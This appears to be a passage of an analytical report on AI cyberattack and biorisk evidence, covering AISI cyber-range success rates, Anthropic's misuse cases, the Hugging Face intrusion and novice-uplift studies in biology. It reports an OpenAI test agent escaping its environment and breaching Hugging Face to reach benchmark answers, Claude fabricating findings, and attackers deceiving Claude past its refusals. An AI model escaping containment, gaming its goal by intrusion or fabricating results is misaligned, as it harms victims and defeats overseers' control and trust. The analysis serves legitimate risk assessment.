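An agent with a true success rate p succeeds in all of twelve independent runs with probability p^12. At p = 78%, that probability is about 5%, so a perfect score in twelve runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that fails more than one time in five. The table gives the lowest and highest true success rates compatible with each result, with 95% confidence for each limit.

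| Model and range | Successes | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, later report | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76% | 100% |
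| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78% | 100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes in their twenty combined runs about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI reasonably excluded the run because the fault was unrelated to the model. Counting it as a failure would reduce the lower limit from 76% to 66%.

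Even at the cautious figure of 78% per attempt, an attacker who could make three independent attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The uncertainty matters more to an attacker who has only one chance. To show a true success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, AISI would need 299 successes in a row. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, so the cost of running the model is not a major obstacle to larger samples.

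More runs on Zero Energy would still measure success on only one network, which can be misleading. In METR's results, GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length. Twelve runs on twelve different networks would therefore reveal more about an attacker's prospects than another hundred on Zero Energy.

### A jump on one range, a smaller rise across many targets

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and never solved the Zero Energy range. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and in AISI's test it succeeded every time it finished a run. AISI therefore had almost no time to watch an unreliable capability become dependable on that range, because the first demonstration and the evidence of dependability came from the same set of runs.

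When Irregular tested the same two models on real systems, the share of challenges solved rose far less abruptly, from 15% to 38%. One task can go from impossible to routine as soon as a model can get past its hardest part, while an average over hundreds of tasks rises as models master them one by one. AISI's result shows that a sudden jump can happen on a particular target, but not that agents became reliable against company networks in general between July and the autumn.

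Sol's failure is also not conclusive. Thesis9 reports that AISI cautioned that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even twelve failures in twelve attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. At that rate, an attacker who tried twelve times would expect two or three successes.

On the older ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anyone who can pay for more tokens can do the same without extra skill. A model that seems incapable may only have run out of budget, so Irregular's advice to report how much evaluators spent before giving up applies to whole attacks as well as to searches for flaws.

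### Cyber time horizons

AISI also measures time horizons on a larger set of shorter tasks, each testing a single cyber skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded both trends. AISI says it is too early to tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

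At one doubling every 4.7 months, progress from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight-hour tasks would take about two years. But by spring 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six, and the sixth too when AISI removed the token limit. The comparison overstates the acceleration somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model for cyber work when it came out.

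Several things make the exact horizons uncertain:

- The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell where the newest models would start to fail.
- AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.
- Each attempt had only 2.5 million tokens, one fortieth of the maximum budget on the ranges. Without this cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon at all.

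The doubling time before Mythos Preview is more robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months since late 2024, from METR's separate measurements on general software. This agreement is useful because AISI and METR use different tasks, though they test many of the same models.

A model that is reliable at individual skills may not yet be reliable at a whole attack, so results on isolated tasks alone can overstate how often it would succeed. The newer Mythos Preview completed every long isolated task on every attempt, but it finished The Last Ones only six times in ten, even with a far larger budget. The range requires the agent to plan over many steps, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes.

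### Missing defenders and a head start

The most serious objection to AISI's results is that no one was defending the simulated networks. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and little defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. The tests therefore can't show whether an agent could avoid detection, keep its access or do lasting damage on a live network.

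Speed would matter much more if the networks had defenders. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. At GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours, an attack would escape detection only about 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours the chance is 20%, and at its fastest time it is 57%. The 10% rate is invented, and a real team might notice an intruder in minutes or not for months. Still, two agents with the same perfect score could have very different chances against a company that monitors its network.

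The agents showed little sign of being able to hide well. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the NCSC expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable. But detection helps only if somebody acts on it, and many organisations have nobody monitoring their networks at night.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The result is therefore better evidence about spreading through a network than about entering it from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. In The Last Ones, models had initial access by design, so the error made the two ranges more alike than intended.

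Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That could make it easier to attack, because there is less to search, or harder, because there are fewer openings and no employees to deceive. AISI also kept the models off the internet. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing this test doesn't show the most the models can do.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's warning that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC also considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. That ability would be enough for a criminal willing to target any poorly defended company.

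### Who can get the capability, and at what price

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards off. The public gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards on, and OpenAI added further vetting for people who want broader access. OpenAI intends the more permissive version for a small group of approved security users, whom it still monitors. So a success rate near 100% in the test could be close to zero for an ordinary customer, depending on how well the safeguards work, which AISI's results do not measure.

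Open-weight models remove much of this barrier, because users can modify them and no company can withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading ones trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On isolated tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few ranges. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

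The delay leaves little time for defenders who have to replace old equipment. If it holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, would appear between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable capability in open-weight models during 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate cannot be used to predict whether these models will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag measured during steady progress may not hold when capability jumps suddenly, and a developer may choose not to release a model that makes such a jump.

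Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost:

| Model | Model files public? | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | about $85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | $1.19 |

A cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts, which helps if the model sometimes completes the task but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. One run on Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, however, V4-Pro did worse on average than Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps before stalling.

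The open-weight models do save money on tasks that both models in a comparison solve reliably. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro each solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Once a cheap open-weight model can do a job reliably, an attacker has little reason to pay for a better model or risk being caught by its developer.

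AI agents have thus become dependable at whole network attacks in tests before becoming easy for attackers to access. The first completion came in April 2026 and the perfect scores in the autumn, but anyone without privileged access still has to get past safeguards or use a weaker model. Each success costs $168, so money is already a minor obstacle. If the threshold claim is right, the number of attackers who use agents for complete intrusions should rise most sharply after open-weight models can finish such attacks dependably, rather than at the time of AISI's announcement. Attackers already use AI in other ways. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because of cheap open-weight models.

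## Recorded cyberattacks carried out with AI

Simulated networks can show only part of what attackers can do with AI. The most detailed public accounts of real attacks come from Anthropic, which can see what people ask its Claude models to do and publishes selected cases. Anthropic reports that attackers broke into real organisations with Claude's help months before any model could finish a simulated attack by itself.

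### A lone extortionist in 2025

The first of these cases involved one criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic reported in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) that this "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic describes data stolen from several victims, but doesn't say how many organisations the criminal broke into or whether any paid.

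The extortionist was probably not a beginner, since the agent worked from a file of the criminal's preferred methods. In an interview quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, used the case to illustrate how one "sophisticated actor" could now do the work of a team. If so, AI made up for a lack of colleagues more than a lack of training. Anthropic also reported that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware. That is better evidence that AI helps novices, although having ransomware doesn't guarantee an income, as many of LockBit's affiliates found.

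It is less clear how much of the work the AI did. Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", and Anthropic says the model decided which data to take and how much to demand. But in November the company described the people in this case as "very much in the loop".

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a professional, well-funded team that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

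Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen logins and decided which data to keep. They also had to deceive the model about the purpose of the work, since Anthropic trains it to refuse to help with cyberattacks.

In one example from the report, people spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took the AI 1 to 4 hours. In another, they spent 5 to 20 minutes and the AI took 2 to 6 hours. The AI worked 18 to 30 minutes for each minute of human work, so one person could in principle supervise about twenty such operations at once.

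Those few minutes of judgement may have made a large difference. Anthropic detected this campaign seven months before AISI first reported a model finishing one of its ranges. Real targets differ from those ranges, and the spies could drop any target that proved too hard. Still, the campaign suggests that an agent can help a skilled team well before it can reliably carry out whole attacks, because people can step in where it is weakest.

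### Whether invented results limited the harm

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the campaign. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check every result carefully, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company doesn't say how often the errors occurred, how long the checking took or whether any target escaped because of them.

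Some of these errors would only have slowed the team down. A false login wastes a few minutes, because trying it shows that it doesn't work. If one in five reported logins is real and each takes three minutes to test, finding a working one takes 15 minutes on average, which a state can easily spare. Judging whether a document is secret or merely obscure takes more knowledge, and a novice might spend days on material that anyone could download.

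Checking the model's claims also doesn't reveal what it missed. If Claude overlooked a real way into a network, the operators had no claim to check and may have moved on. Such errors would have reduced the number of successful intrusions, but Anthropic's account doesn't cover them.

Delay can also limit harm when someone is trying to stop the attack. The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. If checking doubles the time per target, a team with a month before it is shut out can attack only half as many. A well-funded team can make up for this by adding staff, but a lone attacker can't. The false results therefore probably reduced the amount stolen somewhat, but there is no evidence that they caused most of the 25 or so failures. Good defences or the bans could equally have caused those.

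Later cases suggest that attackers learned to work around the models' unreliability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several groups that routinely checked their results. One group retested its agents' findings before relying on them, and a lone hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) had agents vet findings from different AI models. As in searches for software flaws, an unreliable model can be useful when its output is easy to check.

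### Operations in 2026

The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. These are its main cyber cases:

| Attackers | Skill | Work done by AI | Targets | Known intrusions | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to the Russian state | Professional | Much of the operation, from scouting to sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations | Total not given; mail stolen from at least 8 organisations | Choosing each target, refining the automation |
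| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Varied; some advanced | Nearly all of it in one large theft | Total not given | Several; one exposed the data of about 200 client organisations | Setting goals, extortion |
| Chinese-speaking spies | At least two were computing students | Scouting and research, partly unattended | About 50 organisations | 3 described | Development, some of the live intrusions |
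| Russian-speaking extortionist | Experienced | Some attacks without supervision | About 30 AI companies in four days, plus earlier targets | Total not given; at least 2 | Setting the scope for each target |
| French-speaking hacktivist, working alone | Unclear | Scouting, code review, help with new tools | 42 organisations | At least 14 | Choosing targets, using the stolen data |

The hacktivist has the clearest success rate, at one in three. That is about twice the rate of the 2025 espionage team, if a "handful" means five. But the hacktivist targeted political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, which are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. The difference could also be due to chance, because the numbers are so small. The harm was serious. One theft exposed about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and the hacktivist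 built a service for looking up supporters of a political movement by name.

Anthropic's cases support the claim that small groups can now do what used to take large ones. They do not establish its stronger conclusion, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Two of the Chinese-speaking spies were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The hacktivist produced a lot of custom software but used an agent to write code, so the software is weak evidence of the hacktivist's own skill. None of the cases has a comparison group, so Anthropic's statements about uplift are informed judgements.

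The skill that matters may also have changed. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they set agents to work together (orchestration), rather than in technical skill. Orchestration is also a skill, so this doesn't mean that novices have caught up.

Ready-made software makes orchestration easier. The 2025 espionage team built its own system for coordinating agents, but by 2026 the hacktivist and the Russian-speaking extortionist were using publicly available ones. Stolen access to AI models also cut costs, and the hacktivist relied on it for a month. The shift from custom to public systems resembles the earlier spread of packaged exploits and happened within a year. But the models improved over the same months, so it is unclear from these cases whether the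 ready-made software, the better models or the example set in 2025 brought in the new attackers.

More autonomy did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. Anthropic argues that autonomy mainly cuts the cost of an attack, which makes poorer targets worth attacking. For example, suppose an intrusion takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, and a certain kind of target brings in $500 on average, counting failed attempts. Each attempt would cost $4,000, so attackers would lose money. If an agent cuts the human work to two hours, the cost falls to $200 plus the price of running the agent, and thousands of such targets may become profitable at about the same time. A steady fall in costs could therefore cause a sudden rise in attacks, as expected under the threshold claim.

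Anthropic found no cyberattacks in this period that used its Fable or Mythos models, which include its most capable models. The attackers used weaker Anthropic models, mostly with familiar methods, which fits criminals' usual preference for tools that already work. But the stronger models also had tighter safeguards or restricted access, so the attackers may have wanted to use them and been unable to. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and none worked.

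### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most autonomous intrusion on record had no malicious user. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's network and run the whole intrusion by itself. The agent obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models or the software the company distributes.

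Hugging Face did not know whose agent had breached its platform. Five days later, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI said the agent broke in to try to meet the goal of its test (FBC News, *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform*, 2026). Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the agent reached the solutions to the benchmark OpenAI was testing it on. Nobody had asked for the intrusion, so it is not evidence that more people want to misuse AI.

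The attack that Hugging Face reconstructed shows that AI agents can sustain a long attack on a live network. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, or about one every ten seconds if they were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend. The methods were ordinary, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that only the speed and autonomy were new.

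OpenAI's test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, both with reduced restrictions. Sol never solved AISI's hardest range, but it took part in the successful attack on Hugging Face a few months before AISI published that result. The prototype may have done the difficult parts, or Hugging Face may have been easier to enter than the range. Either way, a model that fails one demanding simulation may still be able to harm real networks.

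A single intrusion can't establish a success rate, but this one was not unique. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. That makes a fluke unlikely, but the rate still depends on how many times the companies ran their agents. A hundred breaches in a million runs, for example, would be a rate of only 0.01%. Measuring how often the same agents succeed when someone deliberately directs them at a target would also require a different kind of test.

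Unlike AISI's ranges, the incident involved a working defence. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intruder, but only after it had moved through several internal systems. Staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. They switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Safeguards that deter attackers can therefore also delay defenders, at least until they find another model.

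### What company reports miss

Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. It believes its cases reflect what happens with other advanced models, but it cannot see attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. If attackers move to such models, companies could report fewer cases while attacks increase.

The published cases probably exaggerate how often attackers succeed. Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and novel, so attackers who tried and gave up are unlikely to appear. If a hundred people try and five do serious damage, a report on those five makes the tools look far more reliable than they were for the whole group. Safeguards also skew the record, because a refusal may stop someone who would have succeeded with an unrestricted model.

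The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of change. Anthropic's 832 bans average about 65 a month, but a rise in that figure could result from more attackers, better detection or more customers.

Outsiders can check few of the details, although Microsoft described part of the Russian operation in July 2026, before Anthropic published its own account. The Hugging Face intrusion is better corroborated than any of the Claude cases because the victim and the developer both described it.

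Public reports also lag the attacks by months. Anthropic published the espionage case two months after detecting it, and its 2026 report came out up to nine months after the activity it covers. That report's coverage ends in August 2026, before AISI published models' perfect scores on Zero Energy, so it can't show whether attackers have benefited from models that good.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the cases it reported. The article is mainly about biology, where stopping a project early may prevent all of the harm. In the cyber cases, disruption often came too late for the victims, since banning an account doesn't recover stolen records. The hacktivist had compromised at least 14 organisations before Anthropic intervened.

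### Incident statistics

Government statistics avoid some of these problems because victims can report an attack whichever model the attacker used. Britain's NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But the total number of incidents it handled barely changed, from 430 to 429. In the United States, the FBI's internet crime centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023.

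Most of that growth in losses and serious incidents came before the AI-run campaigns that Anthropic reported, so a further rise after 2025 would not by itself show that AI was responsible. A better test would compare the kinds of attack that agents make much easier with the kinds they hardly affect. If AI is driving the change, only the first group should rise above its earlier trend.

The NCSC's report of a rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 is more directly relevant, and the link it draws to cheap open-weight models fits the threshold claim. But investigators may also have become better at recognising AI or more likely to look for it. Even careful investigators can get the circumstances of an attack wrong. For five days in July, anyone counting attacks would probably have mistakenly recorded the Hugging Face intrusion as the work of criminals or spies.

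### Predictions about terrorism

None of the Claude cases comes close in scale to the attacks that most worry some researchers. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how AI might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first such event. In an interview with Pazzanese, Casper defined the event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If all 17 organisations in the 2025 extortion case had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of $1 billion. The victims' other costs would add to the damage, but probably not enough to reach that threshold.

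Casper expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. If that is right, the most capable model may matter less than the most capable one a terrorist can use. The recorded attacks fit this pattern so far, since none involved Fable or Mythos models, but criminals, spies and a hacktivist carried them out rather than terrorists.

AI could also help terrorists in ways short of a major event. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) describes the expected effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses, which is close to the smooth view. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, has already made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Terrorists have historically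 favoured technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and a general-purpose chatbot fits that description better than a system that can occasionally do something extraordinary.

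## Desk studies of AI help with biology

Researchers try to measure in advance whether AI would make a biological attack easier. Much of the evidence comes from desk studies, in which a model, or a person using one, answers questions, drafts a plan or writes code without entering a laboratory. Testing a model alone measures how much it knows, but researchers need a trial with people to learn how much of that knowledge reaches the user.

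### The first trials with people

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial by RAND, a US research organisation. Twelve teams of three planned an imaginary attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Because an attack needs both, the overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan with a 9 and a 1 got 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5.

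Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was satisfactory. But the trial was too small to show that the chatbots were useless, since the published figures imply that the true effect could be anything from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. One chatbot also refused many questions. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Three extra teams, all with chatbots, produced the lowest, third-lowest and highest scores of the fifteen, although the highest came from a less strict scoring process.

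OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students worked individually on five research tasks. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may not have come from their training. Walsh (2024) argued that both trials were inconclusive and more useful as guides to further research.

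By May 2025 the measured help was much larger. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Both models had their safeguards removed. The Opus 4 average was about 2.5 times the internet-only average, compared with a ratio of about 1.5 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same rubric.

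The evidence that newer models help more is stronger within this series than in a comparison with the 2024 trials, because those trials used different tasks and scoring. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) nevertheless presents the result as an update to RAND's. It also reports that people using Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors, although every participant made at least one. A plan with a critical error can fail even if it earns most of the marks.

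Outsiders can't judge what 63% means, because Anthropic keeps the rubric private. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that even the range of possible scores is unclear. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk is a fivefold uplift, which would require a score of 125%. Still, most developers had published less. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, but it left out OpenAI's trial from the year before.

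### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The best-known model score in this field comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio designed to measure how well someone can troubleshoot a virology experiment. Most questions include an image, and they draw on practical knowledge, including tacit knowledge, that a web search is unlikely to turn up. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out a misuse project from start to finish.

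Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%, according to eWeek. It outscored 94% of the experts but still got more than half of the questions wrong.

Both scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and the judgements are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets the whole question right about 22% of the time, and someone who does so 87% of the time gets it right about 44% of the time. A nine-point lead per statement therefore roughly doubles the score.

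The result shows that a 2025 model knew more than most specialists about a kind of problem that novices find very hard, but the implications for risk are less clear. Ho and Berg consider a low score on such tests reassuring but a high one ambiguous. The test supplies a clear description of the problem and a list of possible answers. A novice whose experiment has failed has neither, and may not notice the detail that would let a model diagnose the fault. Scores from different times may also not be directly comparable, since eWeek gives the number of questions as 322 and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 279.

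The AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen the same progress on its own questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a model first matched its expert baseline in 2024 and that later models exceeded it by up to 60%. AISI also tested non-experts. Those with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That ratio doesn't show how many of them succeeded.

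### The 2026 study of novices

The broadest desk study so far, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), covered eight sets of tasks and let people use several models at once. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or psychology, and they worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

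| Task set | Type of work | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | One long design task in several parts | 13 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming for laboratory problems | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with short answers | 6 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Diagnosing failed experiments | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical questions about work with pathogens | 1.5 hours |
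| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Questions about basic laboratory methods | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Interpreting papers, figures and biological data | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours |

Novices with models did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets. They scored 28% against 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41% against 10% on the pathogen test. Their scores generally rose as they spent longer on a task, while the internet-only group's scores hardly changed.

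Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. In their adjusted estimate, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with models. This is a large uplift, but novices with models were still wrong more than four times out of five.

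The exception was the longest task, on which novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key published paper, and they suspect this left little for a model to add. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and condensing the right source. But only about 15 people attempted this task, and its instructions accidentally left out one required part, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Users also could not overcome some of the models' limits, since neither group scored anything on one of the three programming tasks.

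On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31% on the pathogen test, but they did better than the novices in molecular biology, scoring 33% to the novices' 25%. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. There was also no group of experts with models. The results therefore show that a novice with AI can match an expert without it on some written questions, but they don't show that AI has closed the gap between novices and experts.

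The study's conclusion about safeguards is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of difficulty with safeguards in the notes of 89.6% of the participants who used models, and infer that the safeguards hardly hindered them. But many of the tasks were exam questions, which give a model less reason to refuse than an openly harmful request does. When the team ran four models without human participants on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the requests. Language models also classified the notes, apparently not very well, since they recorded refusals for 25% of the participants who used models and 22% of those who had none. Some people worked both with and without models and may have mentioned an earlier refusal, but that probably doesn't explain a figure as high as 22%.

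### Why novices scored lower than the models

The models often did better alone than in the hands of a novice. The table compares scores on four of the sets.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 11% (average), 21% (best) |

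In molecular biology, novices would have got about twice as many questions right by copying the best model's answers, but they couldn't have known which model was best until the answers were marked. An average model is a fairer comparison, and novices matched it on the pathogen test. Strict marking also widens the gap between novices and models, because a user who overrules the model on a single statement can lose the whole question.

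The last row is weak evidence that people add something of their own. It covers only 18 questions, so 28% is five right answers, and two fewer would have put the novices below the best model. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on that set early because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

A user can fail to get an answer out of a model by leaving out a detail or asking only part of the question, and can also fail to recognise a right answer. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and 83% tried to check the models' output. But novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so their own judgement may often have made the answers worse.

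Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When novices were 100% sure of an answer, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35% of the time. If a project depended on five answers that novices with models were 100% sure of, and the errors were independent, all five would be right about 2% of the time. Real projects involve many decisions that are easier than these questions, but they also involve many more than five.

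This weakness limits the value of repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering with harmless organisms. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 81%. Anthropic considers the average more realistic, because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. Most written answers in biology can't be checked automatically, as results were in the searches for software flaws, so peak capability is a much worse guide to what a user will get.

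Novices in the study got less from the models than the models could provide, because many lacked the skill to get the best available answer and to know when to trust it. Scale AI, which helped run the study, concludes that a model's capability doesn't determine risk by itself. The gap between what models can provide and what novices get from them could shrink without a new model, as people get used to working with AI or as developers make chatbots better at asking for missing details. Earlier measurements of uplift would then be out of date.

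### From a written answer to a finished project

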